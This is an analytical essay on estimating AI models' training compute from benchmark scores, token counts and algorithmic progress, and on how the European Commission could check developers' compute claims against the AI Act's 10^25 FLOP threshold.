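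Differences in wordiness between developers can be larger still. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) divides the number of tokens a model writes by the amount of work a puzzle requires, and finds a range from 13.7 to 127. That ninefold difference could change an estimate of training compute nearly fivefold, even if compute had nothing to do with it. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 76% and 75% of the puzzles correctly, but Gemini used 2.3 times as many tokens. Gemini was usually right when it finished, and its main weakness was running out of token budget. A larger budget would therefore have raised its score without any change to its training.

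The gap in tokens also depends on the score at which the models are compared. Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 82.0% with 3,200 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash at max effort scored 82.5% with 83,600. That 26-fold difference would look like a tenfold difference in training compute. But if extra tokens barely raise DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score near max effort, it could have scored almost as well with far fewer, and comparing the models at 75% might give a much smaller gap.

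### Overtraining small models

Overtraining, or training a small model on far more data than is best for a fixed training budget, biases the estimate downwards. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), citing Villalobos and Atkinson, says that overtraining and distillation save about one order of magnitude of inference compute for every one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute.

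Suppose two models get the same score with the same number of tokens, and one has a tenth of the other's active parameters. By that rule, the smaller model took 10 to 100 times as much training compute, but a comparison at equal tokens would suggest they took the same amount.

A comparison at equal FLOP is more accurate because it accounts for the small model using less compute per token. At an exchange rate of 1.4, the tenfold saving would look like 5.2 times as much training compute. The estimate would still be between 1.9 and 19 times too low. This error is a problem for a regulator because a heavily overtrained model could exceed the EU's threshold and still appear to be well below it.

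### Tuning for benchmarks

A developer can train a model on problems that closely resemble those in a benchmark, and the benchmark's own questions may also end up in the training data. A model that has seen a question before may need very little reasoning to answer it, so its score rises and its token count falls. Both changes make its training compute look larger.

Newer models have had more opportunity for this, because benchmark questions spread across the internet over time. An outsider can reduce the problem by using questions written after the model's release or questions their owner has kept private. Comparing old and new questions of similar difficulty would also indicate the size of the effect. The usual collections of published scores don't allow this, since developers choose many of the benchmarks they report and know the questions in some of them.

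### General algorithmic progress

Researchers often combine these causes, along with better model designs and training data, into a single rate of algorithmic progress, the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU. The improvement works out to two to five times a year.

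The same article reviews wider estimates by Ho and colleagues, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by Aaron Scher of MIRI, and ends with its author's own best guess:

| Estimate | Mainly covers | Times less training compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
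| Scher, 2025 | Pretraining, with some later training | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI article, best guess | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The first three ranges are 95% intervals and the last two are 80% intervals. Other summaries are no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six per year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three to 60.

Scher's estimate is the highest partly because of what it measures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute with which any model had reached each of several capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index. From 2023 to 2025, the median rate of decline was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was about 60 times. But many of the later models reason at length. In a discussion under the paper, a reader objected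 to this and to the likelihood that developers had tuned later models for benchmarks. Scher acknowledged the tuning problem and replied that reasoning training is itself algorithmic progress, but allowed that extra inference might make the comparison improper. The objection about reasoning rules out using Scher's rate to correct an equal-token comparison, because that comparison has already removed the benefit of longer reasoning and the correction would remove it again.

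The lower estimates have a different weakness, which is that they barely include the training that makes models reason well. An outsider cannot fix this by adding separate corrections for distillation and brevity to a general rate, because the rate already reflects some of both effects.

A single rate also assumes that an innovation helps small and large models equally. One study in the Epoch AI review found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If other innovations follow this pattern, a correction measured on small reference models would be too small for a large commercial one. The study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so they don't show whether the pattern continues at the sizes that matter for regulation.

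Comparing models released at the same time avoids the need for a yearly rate, but it doesn't account for differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over the whole period it covers, while techniques particular to one developer changed efficiency by up to 61 times. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, but took about a fifth of the compute. Another model from the same developer would usually be a better reference, although the 2026 study also finds large differences in efficiency within companies. That study covers only models that do not reason, and the differences may have grown since, because Prucs and colleagues found that the efficiency of open models became more varied during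 2025 as reasoning models appeared.

### Correcting the FrontierMath comparison

The two OpenAI models in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example show how much these rates matter. Between April and December 2025, the number of tokens needed for a score of about 27% fell by a factor of 8.6. With an exchange rate of 1.4, this looks like a 4.65-fold increase in training compute. Progress at three times a year would account for a factor of 2.1 over eight months, and progress at six times a year for a factor of 3.3. Dividing 4.65 by these factors gives the increase that training compute might still have to explain:

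| Progress per year | Effect over eight months | Implied training compute of GPT-5.2, relative to o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 2.9 times as much |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 2.2 times as much |
| 6 times | 3.3 times | 1.4 times as much |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | The same |
| 20 times | 7.4 times | 1.6 times less |
| 50 times | 13.6 times | 2.9 times less |

The best guess in the Epoch AI article has an 80% interval of a factor of 2 to 50 per year. Across that interval, the same fall in tokens could mean that GPT-5.2 had anywhere from just over a third of o4-mini's training compute to almost three times as much, so an outsider could not tell which model had more.

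The figure of 4.65 is uncertain for other reasons too. It would be 6.4 with the exchange rate of 1.16 that Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply. If GPT-5.2's higher price per token reflects more computation, the model reduced FLOP by only about a factor of three, which would look like 2.2 or 3.4 times as much training compute, depending on whether the exchange rate in FLOP is 1.4 or 0.9.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

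GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 should be a good test of the method, because the better model probably had less training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which does not reason before answering, in February 2025, and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI judges it very likely that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

OpenAI has not published the total training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which would be roughly 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Its argument about GPT-5 is less direct. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training let developers cut pretraining by about a factor of ten for the same performance. It also thinks that competition left OpenAI too little time to apply reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5,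 so OpenAI did as much as it could on a smaller model.

GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, so a check based on raw scores would put the two in the wrong order. The question is whether they change places when GPT-5 does little reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) tested GPT-5 at each effort setting:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index |
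|---|---|---|
| High | 68 | 82 million |
| Minimal | 44 | 3.5 million |

GPT-5 scores 24 points lower when it uses 1/23 as many tokens. At minimal effort, it scored close to GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning OpenAI model, and used substantially fewer tokens. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), put it slightly below GPT-4.1.

This fits Epoch AI's account that much of GPT-5's lead comes from reasoning. However, there seems to be no published test of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the same questions with equal numbers of tokens, so it is unknown whether their scores would rank the models in the same order as their training compute. GPT-4.1 can't substitute for GPT-4.5, because it is a different model and OpenAI has not published its training compute either.

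Anyone running the test would have to choose the right GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model that succeeds GPT-4o and a separate thinking model that succeeds o3. ChatGPT used both, while the API gave developers the thinking model and smaller versions of it. Testing the fast model in ChatGPT would provide no evidence about the thinking model's training compute.

The result would also be hard to interpret. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six a year, it would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 in the five months between the releases, so GPT-5 could match GPT-4.5 with about half the compute. But if GPT-4.5 came out ahead, that might be because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to reason at length, and it may do worse with almost no reasoning than a model built to answer immediately.

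The nearest available comparison between models that do not reason is between GPT-4.5 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 the worse of the two at coding. Epoch AI puts even the next Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet, at less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the low estimate for GPT-4.5. If he is right, a coding benchmark would have ranked the two models in the wrong order by training compute, even with no hidden reasoning to correct for.

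## A claimed figure checked step by step

Suppose a developer states that it trained its newest model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. An outsider wants to know whether the model's performance fits that figure and has an open model for comparison. All the figures here are hypothetical:

| | Reference model | Developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A year earlier | Now |
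| Active parameters | 50 billion (published) | 25 billion (estimated from speed and price) |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 (counted) | 4,000 (billed) |
| Inference compute per task (FLOP) | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 60% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^24 (known) | 3 × 10^24 (claimed) |

### The first estimate

The two scores are equal, so only the inference term of the earlier formula remains. With a tenth of the inference compute and an exchange rate of 1.4,

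log₁₀(C₂/C₁) = −log₁₀(0.1) ÷ 1.4 = 0.71

which means the developer's model appears to have had 5.2 times as much training compute as the reference. That comes to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly nine times the claim and well above the threshold.

The newer model also benefited from a year of algorithmic progress. If such progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate falls to 8.6 × 10^24. This is still 2.9 times the claim but now just below the threshold.

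The budgets here are in FLOP, and a rate of 1.4 is near the middle of Villalobos and Atkinson's range. Converting Ruiloba Portilla's token-based rate of 1.4 to FLOP gives about 0.9, which would raise the first estimate to 6.5 × 10^25. Applying his original 1.4 to the token counts, which differ only fivefold, would lower the first estimate to 1.6 × 10^25. These two results use the same data but differ by a factor of four because the conversion assumes that models with more training compute also have more parameters, whereas the developer's model has fewer parameters than the reference.

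### Combining the errors

Every number in this calculation has an error. The errors multiply, so it is easiest to express them in orders of magnitude, where they add. Assume for now that they have these standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical size of error, and about 95% of errors fall within 1.96 of them if they follow a bell curve):

- exchange rate: 0.15
- compute per token: 0.3
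- algorithmic progress: 0.4
- distillation: 0.5
- benchmark scatter, or how far a model's scores stray from what its training compute would predict: 0.3

If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.15² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.78

A 95% interval therefore extends 1.53 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 34, on either side of the estimate, from 2.5 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The claimed 3 × 10^24 FLOP is well inside this range, but the check could have contradicted a claim of 10^23 FLOP, which is outside it.

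### Replacing the guesses

Published figures can replace four of the five assumptions.

For the exchange rate, Ord treats ten times more inference compute as worth three to ten times more pretraining compute. Reading that range as a 90% interval gives a standard deviation of 0.16, almost the same as the assumed value. Ord takes the range from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent support for 1.4. Doubling this error would hardly matter, because the other errors are much larger.

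The test of obscure facts estimates a model's total parameters to within about a factor of three, and the share of parameters that is active varied about threefold among the mixture-of-experts models that Ellis and colleagues tested. Together these give an error of about 0.32 orders of magnitude in compute per token. Dividing by the exchange rate of 1.4 converts this into an error of 0.23 orders of magnitude in training compute.

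The rate of algorithmic progress is more uncertain than assumed. The best guess in Epoch AI's review was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.55 in log10 units. Dividing 2.6 × 10^25 by ten instead of three also lowers the estimate to 2.6 × 10^24, slightly less than the developer claimed.

For benchmark scatter, Epoch AI published seven tests of its own method. Four left out a single model and are in the earlier table. In the other three, it left out the whole Llama 3 family and estimated each member's compute from the remaining models:

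| True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Over all seven tests, the typical error (the root mean square) is 0.36 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI compared each model with a curve fitted to several others. A comparison with a single reference model would be less accurate, because the reference also deviates from the curve. If both models typically deviate by the same amount, the error rises to 0.51 orders of magnitude.

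There seems to be no published distribution for the effect of distillation, so 0.5 remains a guess. For a rough comparison, GPT-5 and Grok 4 performed similarly despite an estimated fivefold gap in training compute, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude.

| Source of error | Assumed | Replacement | Share of the new total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 0.15 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Compute per token | 0.3 | 0.23 | 7% |
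| Algorithmic progress | 0.4 | 0.55 | 40% |
| Distillation | 0.5 | 0.5 (still assumed) | 33% |
| Benchmark scatter | 0.3 | 0.36 | 17% |
| Combined | 0.78 | 0.87 | |

Algorithmic progress is now the largest source of error, ahead of distillation. The exchange rate and the compute per token together contribute only a tenth of the variance, though they take the most work to measure from outside.

| | First version | With published figures |
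|---|---|---|
| Progress over the year | 3 times | 10 times |
| Central estimate (FLOP) | 8.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 95% interval, each way | 34 times | About 50 times |
| Lowest plausible figure (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Highest plausible figure (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Claim of 3 × 10^24 | Consistent | Consistent |
| Claim of 10^23 | Contradicted | Consistent |

The claim of 10^23 can no longer be ruled out either, mostly because of the faster rate of progress. With the larger errors but the threefold rate, the lower limit would be 1.7 × 10^23, which would still rule the claim out. Whether an outsider can contradict a thirtyfold understatement of the developer's own figure therefore depends on a yearly rate of progress that researchers have not agreed on.

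The errors are probably not independent either. The yearly rate of progress already includes some of the effect of distillation. If the rate includes all of that effect, the separate allowance for distillation is unnecessary, and removing it narrows the interval to a factor of 25 each way. If the two errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to a factor of about 100.

Distillation makes the estimate too low only when the reference model is the distilled one, so a more careful interval would extend further down than up. That makes a low claim even harder to contradict.

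### What each kind of access would be worth

Suppose the outsider could obtain some of the missing information. Taking out the matching error and combining the rest shows how much each item would help:

| Access | Error it removes | 95% interval, each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 times |
| Verified token logs | The risk of a false count, which the budget leaves out | 50 times |
| Number of active parameters | Compute per token | 45 times |
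| Fixed settings for both models | Half the benchmark scatter (assumed) | 40 times |
| Teacher models and what they contributed | Distillation | 25 times |
| A reference from the same developer and month | Algorithmic progress | 21 times |
| Parameters, settings and teachers together | Three of the above | 15 times |
| All of these | Everything except the exchange rate and some scatter | 3 times |

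"Fixed settings" means that both models get the same questions, harness and tools, at a recorded effort setting, with no fallback model. The assumption that this would halve the scatter is optimistic, because some of the scatter comes from the models themselves.

The calculation assumes that the billed token count is correct, so verified token logs do not narrow the interval. They matter if the count is false, because inflating it tenfold would lower the estimate of training compute by a factor of 5.2, as much as any single error in the table is likely to.

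Knowing which teacher model the developer used, if any, would be less useful than the table suggests. It would settle the matter if there was no teacher. Otherwise the outsider would still need to work out how much the teacher had helped, perhaps by finding a reference model with a similar history.

Most of the improvement comes from the last step, which depends more on luck than on the provider's cooperation, because the developer has to have released another model at about the same time, with known training compute and similar training methods. The two gpt-oss models nearly meet these conditions, but few leading developers publish such pairs.

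A parameter count adds little to the benchmark check, but together with the number of training tokens it makes the check unnecessary. If the developer's model has 25 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, then

6 × (2.5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is exactly the claim. Records of chip use offer a separate test. At 40% utilisation, a training run of this size would take about 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or 44 days on 2,000 of them. If the true utilisation were anywhere between 30% and 50%, those hours would correspond to between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring providers to report both calculations, since a large difference between them may show that one is wrong. Both calculations depend on the provider's own records, but a provider would have to falsify several numbers in a consistent way to pass.

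### What the European Commission can require

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, whether or not the model reaches the threshold, with exemptions for some open-source models. This documentation contains nearly everything the direct calculation needs. INNOQ's *Technical Documentation for General-Purpose AI Models*, an unofficial guide to the relevant annex of the AI Act, lists the number of parameters and the architecture. A copy of the annex from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, also lists the number of data points, the computational resources used for training (for example in FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption.

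The energy figure may not help to check the stated compute. A provider that does not know its energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources, and the two will then agree even if the stated compute is wrong.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the provider must answer. The Commission does not need to show that a figure is wrong before it asks. It could therefore ask the hypothetical developer for training token counts, chip hours, cloud invoices and a list of teacher models, if it could explain why it needed them.

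It would also have to ask which total the developer had reported. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative total, which includes generating private synthetic data. Suppose the developer's 3 × 10^24 is the narrower figure, and that a model with 500 billion active parameters also wrote 8 trillion tokens of private training text for it. Writing that text would have taken another

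2 × (5 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

and the cumulative total would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. The documented figure would be accurate and the model would still have crossed the line. The guidelines also expect providers to document their assumptions, their method and the uncertainty of the result, so the Commission can ask how the developer reached its number.

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access that this can involve, and the list goes far beyond an ordinary customer's:

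| Access the Commission can request | What it would reveal for this check |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The number of parameters and, with the architecture, how many are active |
| Source code | How the service counts tokens, and whether the model loops |
| Hosting infrastructure | Chips, batch sizes and tokens as the model generates them |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Probably the hidden reasoning itself |
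| The access that the provider's own employees have | Potentially training records as well |

The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and latency, which would let it time a model under known conditions. It may tell the provider to switch off any logging that could record its access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would make it harder for the provider to recognise the Commission's tests and treat them differently. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

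Access to the weights and hosting infrastructure would remove the uncertainty about compute per token and token counts, which is a small part of the error budget. It would not show how many tokens the developer trained on or whether the training data came from a teacher model. The Commission depends on documents or staff willing to talk for that information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool.

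Cloud companies' records of chip use could confirm the size of a training run, but Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act provides the legal authority to demand them. If a developer trains in its own data centres, no cloud company will have these records.

No public account of the AI Office's first requests, in August 2026, mentions a demand to prove a compute figure. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, infers from them that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. He adds that providers of models already in that category received extra questions. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of general-purpose models have to answer them under Article 91, although, as Mondaq explains, a "simple" request creates no obligation to reply for some AI systems. Models released before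 August 2025 may be harder to check for now, because their providers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

### Incentives to misreport

A provider that inflates its reasoning token counts earns more from each answer at the same price per token and makes a claim of low training compute look more plausible. Both incentives are reasons to treat high token counts from a provider near a compute threshold with some caution.

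Understating the reasoning token counts makes the model seem to need very little reasoning, so it looks as if it had more training compute. A developer might do this to impress investors or customers, but it would lose revenue on every answer unless it raised its price per token.

At an exchange rate of 1.4, false counts have to be very false to make much difference:

| Aim | Reported tokens needed | Effect on revenue at the same price per token |
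|---|---|---|
| Make training compute look half as large | 2.6 times the true count | 2.6 times as much |
| Make it look a fifth as large | 9.5 times | 9.5 times as much |
| Make it look twice as large | 38% of the true count | 62% less |
| Make it look five times as large | 11% of the true count | 89% less |

The revenue column excludes charges for input and visible answers, and it is calculated as if customers wouldn't react. Many would, because evaluators publish the cost per task, and a model that suddenly cost nine times as much would lose business to competitors. The provider could lower its price per token to compensate, but then it would earn nothing extra from customers, and its only reason to inflate the counts would be to mislead regulators.

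Developers currently have little reason to risk reporting false token counts to hide their training compute. The check's uncertainty interval spans a factor of about fifty in either direction, so a fivefold understatement would go undetected even with accurate counts. Developers probably have a stronger motive to overstate token counts so they can charge customers more. Audits of billed tokens would therefore mainly protect customers, and would become important for checking training compute only after the larger errors in the estimate had shrunk.

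A developer can also change the evidence without lying. It could train the model to reason at greater length or set a higher default effort level. The provider would have to pay for the extra computation, but every billed token would be real, so no audit of the token count would find anything wrong.

The rules for counting training compute create another lawful option. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply on paper while avoiding its purpose. Since the compute for training a teacher model does not count, a developer could spend heavily on a teacher it never releases and distil it into a smaller model below the threshold. This avoids the risk of a fine for giving the Commission a false figure, and it may also cost less per customer because the smaller model is cheaper to run. If the benchmark check flagged the smaller model, the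 developer could truthfully explain the result.

Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have another reason to cooperate. The Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

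### The precision a threshold requires

The claimed 3 × 10^24 is a factor of 3.3 below the threshold of 10^25. To confirm that the model is below the threshold, an outsider would need an interval no wider than that gap, which requires a combined standard deviation of at most 0.27. The check's standard deviation is 0.87. Having every kind of access in the earlier table would reduce it to 0.24, just enough for this claim.

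Most disputed cases would be closer than that:

| Task | Largest standard deviation that would do (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Distinguish 10^23 from 10^25 | 1.0 |
| Distinguish 3 × 10^24 from 10^25 | 0.27 |
| Detect a difference of 30%, the Commission's error margin | 0.06 |
| Distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 10^25 | 0.02 |

The benchmark check meets only the requirement in the top row. Its standard deviation would have to be about fifteen times smaller to match the Commission's error margin. A benchmark comparison is unlikely ever to be that precise, but a provider with good records could achieve that precision from its own parameter and token counts.

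Taken at face value, the first version of the estimate gives a 47% chance that the developer's model is above the threshold, and the version with published figures gives 25%. Both calculations ignore everything else an outsider might know, such as how many chips the company owns. Epoch AI uses such information and still lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out being above it.

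Other proposed limits would not help much. Erben and colleagues suggest moving the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which is also inside both intervals. According to Ruiloba Portilla's summary, MIRI's proposed treaty would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. The interval with published figures extends from 5 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^26, so the model's training run could either require approval and oversight or be prohibited.

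But the Commission doesn't need 95% confidence to send a letter. Erben and colleagues propose investigating further when a model performs unusually well for its reported compute. A first estimate of 2.6 × 10^25 against a claim of 3 × 10^24 would be a reasonable trigger, even though the correction for progress might remove the whole discrepancy. Many of the models selected this way would have accurate figures and perform well because of good algorithms or a strong teacher model. Asking each provider for its parameter count, training tokens and chip hours would cost far less than the benchmark runs and would usually settle the question.

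The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, as Erben and colleagues point out, so it can act even if the claimed figure is right. If the hypothetical model matches the scores of models trained with several times as much compute, those scores may be a better reason for scrutiny than doubt about the 3 × 10^24 figure.
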